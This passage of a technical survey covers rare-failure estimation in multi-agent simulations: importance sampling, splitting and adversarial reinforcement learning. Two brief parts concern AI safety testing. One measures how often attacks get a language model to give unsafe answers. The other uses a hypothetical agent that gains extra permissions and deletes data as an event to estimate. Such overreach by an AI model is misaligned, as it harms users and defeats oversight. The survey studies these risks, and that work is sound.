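Collapse of the whole system behaves differently again. If it means that every agent fails independently, its probability is qⁿ and it soon becomes impossible to find by random testing. But agents that react to one another can also fail in a chain. Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, modelled what happens when aircraft resolve conflicts themselves. Suppose that an aircraft meets r conflicts per mile, and that each conflict makes it search k extra miles of airspace. Each conflict then leads to kr further conflicts on average,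 each of those leads to another kr, and so on. The total is the original number multiplied by

1 + kr + (kr)² + … = 1/(1 − kr).

The rate r is proportional to traffic density, so kr equals the density divided by some critical density. At half the critical density, avoidance manoeuvres double the number of conflicts. At 90% they multiply it by ten, and at the critical density the sum is infinite.

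Sunil and colleagues compared the model with simulations of 25 to 1,000 aircraft, each run with and without avoidance. For two of the three combinations of settings, the predicted critical density was close to the value they got by fitting a curve to the simulation results. When they doubled the required separation, the prediction was almost 53% too low. Avoidance manoeuvres had pushed aircraft over the edge of the simulated area, where the simulator deleted them, which hid part of the chain reaction. Even the fitted values are extrapolations to a point where the curve becomes infinite, so the study doesn't give the probability of a collapse. If a sharp threshold exists, adding agents to a fixed area could take the search from practically hopeless to almost immediate over a narrow range of n, but adding them at fixed density would not bring the system closer to the threshold.

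### Multiplying by the cost of a run

A larger simulation may need fewer runs, but each run takes longer. If c(n) is the average cost of a run with n agents, the expected cost of finding the first failure by random testing is

c(n)/p(n).

The two effects cancel when c and p grow at the same rate. Suppose a run takes one second per agent, in line with the roughly linear growth in most simulators, and q is 10⁻⁵ with ten agents.

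| What counts as failure | How agents are added | Runs, 10 agents | Runs, 100 agents | Time, 10 agents | Time, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | Fixed area | 2,223 | 21 | 6.2 hours | 35 minutes |
| Any collision | Fixed density | 2,223 | 203 | 6.2 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Collision of one named agent | Fixed area | 11,112 | 1,011 | 31 hours | 28 hours |
| Collision of one named agent | Fixed density | 11,112 | 10,102 | 31 hours | 281 hours |

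The search cost stays nearly constant as n grows for any collision at fixed density and for a named agent in a fixed area, because c and p both grow roughly in proportion to n. For a named agent at fixed density, the other 90 agents add to the cost of each run but barely raise the chance of a failure. If the simulator did full work on every pair, c would grow as n², and p would keep pace only for any collision in a fixed area. When all n agents must err, p falls as n grows, so the search needs more runs and each run costs more.

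At fixed density, a run with 100 agents is much like ten separate runs with ten agents each. It takes ten times as much computation as one of the small runs and contains about ten times as many collisions. A tester who only wants to find a collision between two agents therefore gains nothing from the larger simulation. The larger simulation becomes necessary for failures that ten agents can't produce, such as a long chain reaction.

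## Estimating rare failure probabilities with many agents

The formula c(n)/p(n) gives the cost of finding one failure, but estimating p costs more. If a tester makes N independent runs under the disturbance model and takes the share that fail as the estimate, its standard error, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(pN)).

This is why estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes 100/p runs. The number of agents affects the number of runs only through p, so the estimate becomes harder when p shrinks as agents are added. If a system fails only when all ten of its agents err, and each errs independently with a probability of 10%, the estimate takes about a trillion runs.

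Adaptive stress testing finds rare failures much faster, but the probability densities it reports, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one ACAS X collision, are not estimates of the failure probability p. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake these figures for evidence of exceptionally low risk. Each density applies to one exact sequence of disturbances, whereas p is the total probability of all sequences that lead to failure, including the many that differ only slightly from that one.

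### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes four steps:

1. The tester chooses a *proposal*, a distribution of disturbances under which the system fails more often than under the disturbance model.
2. The simulator makes N runs with disturbances from the proposal.
3. Each failing run receives a *weight*, which is its probability under the disturbance model divided by its probability under the proposal. If the disturbances are independent, the weight is a product with one ratio for each agent at each step.
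4. The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by N.

Suppose that 20 vehicles surround a tested car and that each brakes hard in 1% of runs, independently of the others. The car crashes if and only if two particular vehicles, A and B, both brake hard. The crash probability p is then 10⁻⁴, and plain sampling needs about a million runs to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

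A tester who knows about A and B can make each of them brake in half the runs and leave the other 18 vehicles alone. A quarter of the runs then end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 10⁻⁴, the correct crash probability. Because every crash has the same weight, 300 runs are enough for a 10% error.

### Why the weights degenerate

A tester who doesn't know which vehicles matter might make each of the 20 brake in a random half of the runs. A quarter of the runs still end in a crash, but the estimate is far worse than one from plain sampling.

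In 83% of crashes under the disturbance model, A and B are the only vehicles that brake. Under the new proposal, that pattern comes up about once in a million runs (1 in 2²⁰). In a typical crash simulated under the proposal, about nine of the other 18 vehicles also brake. This almost never happens under the disturbance model, so the crash has a weight close to zero. After 1,000 runs, the tester would have seen about 250 crashes, but the estimate would have an 85% chance of being more than 100 times too low.

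A low *effective sample size* would be a warning sign in this case. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a version of this measure that ranges from 1, when a single run has all the weight, to N, when all the weights are equal. The value would be low here because a handful of the 250 crashes would have almost all the weight.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed is roughly

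exp(D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. For a rare failure, the two distributions are the disturbances as they occur when the system fails and the disturbances under the proposal. To calculate D, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities and averages it over failures. The unit is the *nat*, and each additional nat multiplies the sample size by e, about 2.7.

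In the vehicle example, A and B contribute 0.69 nats each. If the tester alters only those two, D is 1.4 and exp(D) is 4. Altering the other 18 vehicles as well adds 0.64 nats for each, which brings D to 12.9 and exp(D) to about 380,000. Estimates start to become usable at roughly exp(D) runs, and reaching a stated precision such as 10% takes more.

The contributions add up because the ratios for independent disturbances multiply. Chatterjee and Diaconis work this out for repeated independent trials, where the exponent grows in proportion to the number of trials. With a mismatch of one nat per agent, the sample size would be about 148 (e⁵) for five agents and 4.9 × 10⁸ (e²⁰) for 20. Contributions from each step add up in the same way. For example, a tester might shift the average of an agent's normally distributed acceleration by a fifth of a standard deviation at each of 50 steps. If the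 failure doesn't depend on that agent, these shifts alone add one nat to the mismatch.

One nat per agent is only an illustration, because D depends on how closely the proposal resembles the failures. If all k agents must err, a proposal that makes each agent err in half the runs gives exp(D) = 2ᵏ, which is 256 for eight agents and about a million for 20. A proposal that makes each agent err in 90% of runs gives about 2 for eight agents and 8 for 20. This is still exponential growth, but too slow to matter much at these sizes.

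*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaced the approximate threshold with an exact condition based on the typical values of the same probability ratio instead of its average logarithm. As the problem grows or the failure becomes rarer, the relative error vanishes if and only if these values become negligible compared with N. For plain sampling, the ratio is always 1/p, or 10,000 in the vehicle example. With all 20 vehicles altered, it is about 875,000 for the crashes in which only A and B brake.

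Beh and colleagues also studied Gaussian disturbances that cause a failure when they cross a flat boundary. The best proposal gave accurate estimates with considerably fewer samples than plain sampling. But their analysis suggests that plain sampling may converge faster once both methods have enough samples.

### Changing only the agents and steps that matter

A better proposal leaves irrelevant agents as they are. The table compares four ways of testing the 20 vehicles (arithmetic).

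| Vehicles made to brake in half the runs | Share of runs that crash | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| A and B | 1 in 4 | 300 |
| All 20 | 1 in 4 | 73 million |
| Two chosen at random for each run | 1 in 427 | 49,000 |

The method in the last row works without knowing which vehicles matter. The tester picks a new pair for each run and calculates the weight from the average over all 190 possible pairs. This takes about 160 times as many runs as knowing the right pair, but only a twentieth as many as plain sampling. The factor of 160 grows roughly with the number of pairs, so it is polynomial in the number of agents.

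Restricting the changes to a few critical moments helps for the same reason. Shifting a normally distributed disturbance by one standard deviation adds half a nat at every step where the shift is unnecessary. A tester who shifts the disturbance at all 50 steps of a run when only four matter adds 23 nats, which multiplies the required sample size by about 10 billion.

The tester can underestimate p by picking the wrong agents or missing some. Suppose vehicles C and E can also cause a crash, with the same probability as A and B, so p is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who alters only A and B would see C and E brake together about once in 10,000 runs. After 300 runs, the estimate would almost certainly be close to 10⁻⁴, half the true value. The effective sample size would not reveal the error, because the observed weights would be nearly equal.

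### Learning a proposal

Adaptive stress testing can show which disturbances matter, and Lipkis and Agogino turn its output into a proposal distribution. Their method starts from a failing sequence of disturbances. At each step of a new run, it draws a disturbance from the disturbance model and, with 95% probability, adds the corresponding disturbance from the failing sequence. The new runs therefore stay close to the known failure but vary around it.

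The unshifted 5% limits the ratio at any one step to 20. But the product over ten steps can reach 20¹⁰, about 10¹³, so the limit gives little protection in long runs.

If there are several failing sequences, the method picks one at random and follows it for the whole run. It doesn't blend them, because the blend may not cause a failure. For example, if a steady gust from either side can push an aircraft off the runway, averaging the left and right gusts will keep it near the middle.

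The method also works with a trained policy that chooses the disturbance based on the current state, so one policy can cover many starting positions. Lipkis and Agogino tested this on a small aircraft landing in gusts over ten steps. The aircraft did not try to correct its course, so they could calculate the true failure probability, 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million resampled runs, the estimate was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low, with a standard deviation of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³.

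Plain sampling would have needed about 2 × 10¹³ runs for a comparable error (arithmetic), far more than the 10 million used. But after those 10 million runs the standard deviation was still about a third of the true value, with only one aircraft and ten steps. Lipkis and Agogino did not vary the number of agents. They report that a partly trained policy consistently gives estimates that are too low, and that estimates tend to get worse as runs get longer.

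*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) learns a proposal to estimate how often a language model with a fixed prompt will produce a certain rare output. The proposal is the same model with slightly altered parameters. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its tokens correspond to the steps of a run, and the weight is a product of one ratio per token.

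The relative variance of an importance sampling estimate has two parts. The first depends only on how often the proposal produces the event. The second depends on how unevenly the proposal covers the different ways the event can happen, as measured by the χ²-divergence. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses the same divergence to derive the sample size that importance sampling needs. For the proposal that alters all 20 vehicles, the first part works out to 3 and the second to about 730,000, so producing failures often does not show that a proposal is good.

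Training a proposal to produce a very rare event is difficult because almost no sample contains the event. Yang and colleagues therefore train it on a substitute score calculated from the model's token probabilities. This score can be broader than the event. For example, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes data, rewarding delete commands in general is enough. A score that is too narrow does more damage than one that is too broad, because it steers the proposal away from some of the ways the event can happen. Training also penalizes the proposal for moving too far from the original model and adjusts the strength of this penalty according to the effective sample size.

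The tests covered more than 300 events with independently estimated reference probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, on average 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the reference probability.

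These estimates may be accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two similar systems. Each test involved a single model, so the results give no rate of growth with the number of agents. If several language-model agents exchanged messages, the weight would be a product over every token any of them wrote.

### Splitting a failure into stages

Splitting keeps the original disturbance model and spends more runs on situations that have already gone partly wrong. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, describes a version with fixed levels:

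1. The tester chooses a *score* that measures progress towards failure and a series of rising levels, the last of which is failure itself.
2. The simulator starts M runs and follows each until it reaches the first level or runs out of time.
3. The tester records the share that reached the level, and the simulator saves its complete state for each of these runs.
4. The tester draws M new starting points at random from the saved states, with repeats. The simulator continues from each with fresh random disturbances until the next level.
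5. After the last level, the tester multiplies the recorded shares to get the estimate of p.

The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state or recreate that state by replaying the same random seeds. Air traffic researchers have also used splitting for free flight, in which aircraft choose their own routes.

If stage j succeeds with probability pⱼ, the relative variance of the estimate is approximately

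the sum over all stages of (1 − pⱼ)/(pⱼM).

Suppose that a failure requires eight agents to err one after another, each with a probability of 10%. The failure probability p is then 10⁻⁸, and a tester can use splitting with one stage for each agent. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the relative variance. The total is 0.072, which gives a relative error of about 27%. Splitting therefore needs 8,000 partial runs to reach this error, whereas plain sampling needs about 1/(0.072 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 1.4 billion complete runs.

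With k agents there are k stages, and their errors add up. To keep the relative error fixed, the tester has to increase the runs per stage in proportion to k, so the total number of runs grows as k². The table shows the number of runs needed to estimate the failure probability with a 10% relative error, again assuming each agent has a 10% chance of making an error.

| Agents that must err, k | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting |
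|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | 9,900 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 22,500 |
| 8 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 billion | 57,600 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²² | 360,000 |

If the time per run also grows in proportion to the number of agents, the total time grows at most as k³. Splitting therefore replaces exponential growth with polynomial growth, but only because the errors happen one at a time. If all the agents had to err at the same step, no run would be partway to failure before that step, and saving intermediate states would not help. The variance formula also underestimates the true variance, because it leaves out the shared history of runs that start from the same saved state.

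López tested the method on a model of a wireless network under stress. The network fails if the delay stays above 100 milliseconds for five seconds. The levels are defined by the delay until it reaches the threshold, and then by how long it has stayed above it. With 5 million simulation steps, plain sampling can make only about 4,167 complete runs, so the smallest nonzero probability it can estimate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting produced estimates several orders of magnitude lower with the same number of steps.

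López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, put the lower limit for splitting at about 10⁻⁸ for four stages with at least 100 attempts each. This is the smallest nonzero estimate possible with exactly 100 attempts per stage, and it occurs when each stage has one success. Estimates near this limit may not be accurate.

The paper's version keeps making attempts at each stage until enough have succeeded, which biases the probability estimate slightly upward. With the paper's target of 20 successes and a 10% success rate, the estimate for each stage is about 4.5% too high. The error compounds to about 19% over four stages and about 42% over eight (calculated from the paper's formula). A tester who adds a stage for every agent therefore also has to raise the target number of successes to keep the bias from growing.

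Neither study varied the number of network nodes. Both modelled the whole route as a single queue and changed the traffic load, the delay threshold or the amount of stress. López and Azarbahram also replaced the simulator with a learned model of the delay, and splitting gave similar estimates with either one. A learned model could reduce the computation needed for each run in a large system, but they did not test it on a large system.

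### Where splitting goes wrong

Splitting depends on a score that rises gradually as failure approaches. If the score in the eight-agent example doesn't change until four agents have erred, the first four stages merge into one with a probability of 10⁻⁴. With 1,000 runs, there is then a 90% chance that none reaches the next level, which makes the estimate zero. Miss distance can have this flaw, as in the example of the car that crashes only when other cars box it in on all sides.

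A score can also count safe situations as failures. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard version of splitting with one that learns its score from labelled examples. Both were used to estimate how often small random changes to an image of a handwritten digit would change a classifier's answer. The reference values came from a million random changes per image.

Over 100 images, the average reference probability was 0.403%. The standard version's average estimate was 0.964%, about 2.4 times too high, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an overly loose threshold. The five learned scores gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%. Plain sampling needs only about 25,000 samples to estimate a probability of this size with 10% relative error, so the experiment is better evidence that a poor score causes bias than that a learned score saves runs on very rare failures.

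Wang and colleagues also estimated how often attackers could get a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to produce unsafe answers. The score that worked best in the image experiment gave an average error of 57%. A different score gave 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. On another style of attack, this second score had an error of about 42%, which fell to 2.9% after they recalibrated the score with new labelled data.

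The paper describes its result as the risk for a "fleet" of users, but the result is the success rate of the attacks multiplied by an assumed share of attackers. The users did not interact, and the calculation did not use the number of agents.

Under certain assumptions, SCARCE guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is at most 20 times the probability that the sequence of levels defines. It has no matching guarantee against underestimates, which are the more dangerous error in a safety test.

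Some versions of splitting, including SCARCE, make new runs by altering old ones instead of restarting a simulator. They change a surviving run at random and keep the new version only if its score is still above the current level. If the changes are too small, the new runs are nearly identical to the old ones, so 1,000 runs may contain little more information than a few dozen.

Larger changes mostly fail. If five agents have erred, each with a probability of 10%, and the algorithm redraws the disturbances of all five, they will all err again in only one attempt in 100,000. Changing one agent at a time succeeds more often, but it explores slowly and may never get from one kind of failure to another. Yang and colleagues tested a method that explores a language model's outputs through similar local changes, and it found none of the events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

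Separate routes to failure make the estimate unreliable even with a good score. Suppose two routes each account for half of the failure probability, but one starts slowly and makes up only 0.1% of the runs that reach the first level. If 100 runs reach that level, there is a 90% chance that none of them is on the slow route. The estimate will then be about half the true value, and a tester who repeats the procedure a few times may get results that agree closely but are all too low. In the other 10% of attempts, the estimate will average nearly six times the true value.

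Adding agents usually adds routes to failure. If any two of 20 agents can cause a failure together, there are 190 possible pairs, and 100 surviving runs cannot represent them all. This matters little when the pairs behave alike, because the surviving runs are then representative of the rest. When a few slow-starting pairs account for much of the risk, the tester needs either more runs at every stage or a separate search for each group of agents.

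## Learning a joint adversary: how many samples theory asks for

Lipkis and Agogino trained a policy on 25,000 simulated landings to disturb a single aircraft. A policy that disturbs k agents at once has far more to learn. Theorists have derived bounds on the number of runs a learner needs, and some hardly grow with the number of agents. But the best-known of these apply to finding an equilibrium between the agents, and an equilibrium may contain no failure. Other bounds cover the search for the best joint disturbance, but they rely on assumptions about how the agents' choices combine.

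The most direct approach is a *central adversary*, a single learner that observes the whole simulation and picks the joint disturbance. In Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the learner keeps a table with an estimate of the total future reward for every state, step and joint disturbance. With S states, T steps and A disturbances per agent, the table has

T × S × Aᵏ

entries. For 1,000 states, 50 steps and three speed commands, that is 150,000 entries for one vehicle and about 3 billion for ten. A learner that knows nothing about how the entries relate to each other has to try them all, because any untried one could lead to the failure. Theorists call this the *curse of multiple agents*.

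### Letting each agent learn separately

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, presented an algorithm that avoids the large table. Each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings and keeps only one value per state and step, the future reward it expects from there. At every step of a run, each agent does the following:

1. It draws a disturbance from its own current policy for that state.
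2. It observes its reward and the next state.
3. It moves its value for the old state towards the reward plus the value of the next state, with a bonus that shrinks as the state becomes familiar.
4. It passes the result to a *bandit algorithm*, which makes disturbances that paid off more likely next time.

The bandit algorithm must handle payoffs that change arbitrarily between runs, because the other agents are learning too. In the example with 1,000 states, ten vehicles would store a total of about 2 million values and probabilities instead of 3 billion.

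Earlier algorithms needed on the order of T⁴S²Aᵏ/ε² runs, where ε is the tolerated error in expected reward. Jin and colleagues proved that V-learning needs about

T⁵SA/ε²

runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. An extra vehicle with three commands triples the earlier bound but leaves this one almost unchanged.

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) reduced the dependence on run length. Its algorithm needs about T⁴S(A₁ + … + Aₖ)/ε² simulator steps, where A₁ to Aₖ are the numbers of disturbances available to each agent. V-learning's bound, counted in steps, is T⁶SA/ε². For ten agents with three disturbances each and 50 steps per run, the newer bound is 250 times lower. However, the algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any state, which is difficult with software like ACAS X that doesn't expose its internal state.

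Neither formula is much use for deciding how many runs to do. With 1,000 states, 50 steps, three commands and a tolerance of 0.1, the V-learning formula gives about 9 × 10¹³ runs, which would take roughly 3,000 years at a thousand runs a second.

Both bounds are also proportional to S. If each agent has 100 possible combinations of position and speed, ten agents have 10²⁰ joint states, so the bounds still grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends this kind of result to function approximation, where a formula with adjustable parameters replaces the table of states.

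### Why an equilibrium can miss the failure

V-learning finds an equilibrium, which is not guaranteed to be the best joint policy. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the agents choose independently and none can increase its expected reward by changing only its own policy. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, the agents may coordinate through shared random numbers, and none can gain by ignoring these numbers and following a policy of its own. A *correlated equilibrium* is stricter, because no agent can gain by deviating even after it learns which action the shared numbers assign to it. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated and a coarse correlated equilibrium.

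The bounds above are for coarse correlated equilibria. V-learning needs about A times as many runs to find a correlated equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium with more than two players is computationally intractable in general.

In a failure search, all the controlled agents share one reward, so the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but much worse policies can be equilibria too. Suppose the car under test crashes only if two other vehicles accelerate at the same step. Under the disturbance model, each accelerates with probability 1% and otherwise drives normally. The reward is the log-likelihood, as in adaptive stress testing, minus 100 if there is no crash.

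| | Vehicle 2 drives normally | Vehicle 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 drives normally | −100.0 | −104.6 |
| Vehicle 1 accelerates | −104.6 | −9.2 (crash) |

The best choice is for both vehicles to accelerate. But if both are driving normally, either one that switches to accelerating alone loses 4.6 points and causes no crash. Normal driving is therefore an equilibrium, and an algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium can return it without finding the failure.

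Having a single learner control all the agents doesn't help if its goal is still an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies such a learner and measures its error as the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. By that measure, normal driving in the example has an error of zero. For one-step games with two players, the paper finds that about (A₁ + A₂)/ε² rounds are enough for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

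In general, no algorithm can find the best joint disturbance with a number of samples that grows as slowly as V-learning's bound. If only one of the Aᵏ joint disturbances causes a failure and there is no information about which one, even the best search needs about Aᵏ/2 runs on average, whereas V-learning's bound for a single state and a single step barely depends on k.

Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start. V-learning starts with every disturbance equally likely. In the two-vehicle example, each vehicle then sees the other accelerate half the time, so it does better on average by accelerating too, which makes the crash more likely. If a crash instead requires all k vehicles to accelerate, the chance that the other k − 1 do so is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. Accelerating is the better choice only if this chance is above 4.6%, which holds for up to five vehicles. With six or more, each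 vehicle does better on average by driving normally, which makes the crash less likely.

Increasing the penalty for a safe run from 100 points to 10,000 raises the limit from five vehicles to 12. But with 12 vehicles choosing at random, only one run in 4,096 ends in a crash, so the learner needs thousands of runs to detect the advantage. A tester who suspects that acceleration is dangerous can instead start with policies that accelerate more often. With ten vehicles and the original penalty, this works only if each of the other nine accelerates more than 71% of the time.

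If normal driving is an equilibrium, no single vehicle can get a higher reward by deviating from it. This rules out any crash that one vehicle could cause alone if its unlikely behaviour would reduce the reward by less than the penalty. It does not rule out crashes that require two vehicles to change their behaviour together.

The tester could also treat the search as a zero-sum game between the tested system and one adversary that controls everything else. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so the learner can't settle on a worse one. V-learning finds such an equilibrium in about T⁵SB/ε² runs, where B is the larger of the two players' action counts. The adversary's actions are joint disturbances, so it has Aᵏ of them, and the number of runs again grows exponentially with k. The same is true if the tested system is fixed and only the adversary learns.

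### What the learner has to assume

Finding the best joint disturbance with polynomial effort requires an assumption about how the agents' choices combine. The table shows how many values the learner has to learn for each state under different assumptions, calculated for three disturbances per agent.

| Assumption | 5 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 59,049 | 2.06 × 10¹⁴ |
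| The agents' contributions add up | 15 | 30 | 90 |
| Vehicles on a ring road affect only the nearest two on each side | 1,215 | 2,430 | 7,290 |
| The agents are interchangeable | 21 | 66 | 496 |

These savings are real only if the assumption holds for the failure that the tester is looking for.

### Contributions that add up

Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces*, assumed that the value of a joint action is a weighted sum of d known features. In their additive case, the features separate by agent, so the value in state s is

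q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂) + … + qₖ(s, aₖ),

where aᵢ is the action of agent i. The learner can then find the best joint action by choosing the best action for each agent separately. The formula has to hold for every policy, not just the best one, because earlier work had shown that a linear formula for the best policy alone isn't enough for an efficient search. The method also needs a simulator that can return to states it has already visited, as splitting does.

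With the tolerance and the planning horizon fixed, the number of simulator calls grows as k²d³. If every new agent adds its own features, d grows in proportion to k and the number of calls grows as k⁵. Doubling the number of agents then multiplies the calls by 32.

Without the additive assumption, a direct version of the method needs only about d³ simulator calls, but its computing time grows with the number of joint actions. The limited number of features therefore keeps the number of calls down, and additivity keeps the computing time manageable. A tester could represent any failure by giving every joint disturbance its own feature, but d would then be Aᵏ.

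An "and" condition does not fit the additive formula. Suppose a crash is worth 1 and a safe run 0, and the crash occurs only if two vehicles both accelerate. Under an additive formula, the values for "both accelerate" and "neither accelerates" must have the same sum as the values for "only the first accelerates" and "only the second accelerates". The true sums are 1 and 0, so any additive formula is wrong by at least 0.25 for at least one of the four combinations.

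Tkachuk and colleagues also give a guarantee for formulas that are only approximately right. With an error of 0.25, two agents and four features, the guarantee allows a loss of at least 1 (ignoring constants), which is the full difference between a crash and a safe run.

With two vehicles, an additive formula may still lead the learner to the crash. If the learner fits the formula to runs in which each vehicle accelerates half the time, the formula credits each vehicle with half the value of the crash. If ten vehicles must all accelerate to cause the crash, the credit falls to 0.2% each. In the example with the 100-point penalty, that is 0.2 points, much less than the 4.6 points lost by accelerating, so the learner would choose normal driving.

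Additive values suit failures that agents bring closer one at a time, like a lock that displays how many digits are right.

### Values that rise together

QMIX, a widely used method for training cooperative agents, makes a weaker assumption. Each agent has its own value for each action, and a function f combines these into the joint value. The function can take many shapes but must be *monotonic*, meaning that the joint value never falls when one agent's own value rises. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives from this that the joint maximum is f applied to the agents' individual maxima. The learner can therefore maximise each agent's value separately instead of checking exponentially many joint actions. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this advantage as a side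 effect of the design. For ten agents with three disturbances each, the learner compares 30 values instead of 59,049.

A monotonic function can represent an "and" condition, which the additive formula can't. If a crash needs both vehicles to accelerate, one vehicle accelerating never makes the crash less likely. The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing breaks this pattern because, in the two-vehicle example, vehicle 1 should accelerate if vehicle 2 accelerates and drive normally if vehicle 2 drives normally. *QMIX* (2018) states that QMIX can't exactly represent values for which one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step.

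A tester can avoid the problem by dropping the likelihood term and looking for any failure instead of the most likely one, but some failures remain out of reach. Suppose a tested car is trapped if one neighbour brakes while the other accelerates, regardless of which one brakes. Each neighbour's best action is then the opposite of whatever the other does, and no monotonic function can represent this relationship.

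Monotonic factoring also gives no bound on the number of runs needed. It lets the learner choose a joint disturbance with little computation once the agents' values are known, but the learner still has to encounter a failure before those values can reflect it.

Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, used the idea to train adversaries. They simulated a factory in which four or eight agents visit machines on a 5 × 5 grid to complete their tasks within 50 steps. Their method, QMixMax, turns all agents but one into adversaries that try to stop the remaining one. They trained each set of adversaries for 5,000 runs, then tested it against agents trained in several different ways. They measured the share of normal agents that failed to complete their tasks.

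With four agents, QMixMax produced the most effective adversaries, which made 67% of the normal agents fail. With eight agents, adversaries that had each learned independently did best, making 71% fail with only six adversaries to QMixMax's seven. Phan and colleagues think the larger factory is easier to disrupt because its agents get in each other's way more often. Even agents acting at random made more than half of the normal agents fail there.

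These results don't show how the required training grows, because the number of training runs was the same for both sizes. The adversaries also worked largely by blocking paths, which one of them can do alone, so the experiment was not a demanding test of failures that require several agents to act at once.

The same study deals with another source of growth, the choice of which agents turn hostile. If half of the agents become adversaries, a normal agent could face 35 different adversary teams in a group of eight and 92,378 in a group of 20. Instead of training a separate team for each case, Phan and colleagues train one normal and one hostile policy for every agent (40 policies for 20 agents) and mix them at random in each run. The hostile policies then have to work in any team, including combinations that never came up in training.

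### Influence that fades with distance

In traffic, a vehicle mostly reacts to those nearby. If the influence of a disturbance fades quickly with distance, the learner can keep a separate table for each agent that covers only its neighbourhood. On a ring road where each vehicle reacts to the two nearest vehicles on each side, every table covers five vehicles and has 3⁵ = 243 entries per local state. The total number of entries grows linearly with the number of vehicles and exponentially only with the size of the neighbourhood.

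The neighbourhood must be larger when influence fades more slowly with distance. If influence falls to a tenth with each vehicle further away, ignoring everything beyond the second neighbour on each side leaves out influence that adds up to about 0.2% of a vehicle's influence on itself. If influence only halves each time, the same accuracy requires ten neighbours on each side, and each table grows to 3²¹, or about 10 billion, entries.

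Such a learner is most likely to miss chain reactions. In Sunil and colleagues' model of air traffic, less than 0.1% of a conflict's effect remains after ten rounds of further conflicts at half the critical density, but 35% remains at 90% of the critical density. The assumption therefore becomes less accurate as the system approaches the point where a small disturbance can spread through all of it.

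Physical distance can also be the wrong measure. Two drones at opposite ends of a site may depend on the same radio channel or controller, and a table based on nearby positions would leave out that connection.

Learning theory gives some support for using a known network of dependencies, but its guarantees can be narrow. Tkachuk and colleagues mention earlier work on rewards that depend on a graph of agents, but the guarantees in that work apply only to one-step decisions. A more radical version of the idea splits the joint value into terms for pairs of agents.

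### Interchangeable agents and averages

If the agents are interchangeable, the learner only needs to know how many of them choose each disturbance, not which ones. The number of distinct combinations is then

C(k + A − 1, A − 1),

the number of ways to divide k identical agents among A choices. With seven disturbances, ten agents have 8,008 distinct combinations instead of 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249. The count grows roughly as k⁶ for large k, reaching 230,230 for 20 agents and 1.7 billion for 100.

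Agents in different positions are usually not interchangeable. A car braking directly in front of the tested car is more dangerous than one braking two lanes away. The learner can still use the symmetry by counting how many agents have each combination of position and disturbance. With five positions and seven disturbances, each agent has 35 possible combinations, and ten agents have about 2.5 billion distinct arrangements. There would be 35¹⁰, or 2.8 × 10¹⁵, if the learner tracked each agent separately, and 8,008 if it ignored position.

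Tkachuk and colleagues note that researchers use *mean-field approximations* for very large groups. These replace the individual agents with their average behaviour or with the share of agents taking each action, so the size of the problem no longer depends on k. This works well for congestion, which results from many small contributions rather than from any single agent.

Summarizing the agents by their average works badly when a single deviant agent causes the failure. If one of 100 vehicles travelling at 100 km/h suddenly stops, the average speed falls to 99 km/h, just as it would if every vehicle slowed down by 1 km/h. A learner given only the average can't distinguish the emergency from the harmless change. Tracking the share of stopped vehicles is better, but one vehicle changes that share by only 1 percentage point, and the share doesn't show whether the stopped vehicle is in front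 of the tested car.

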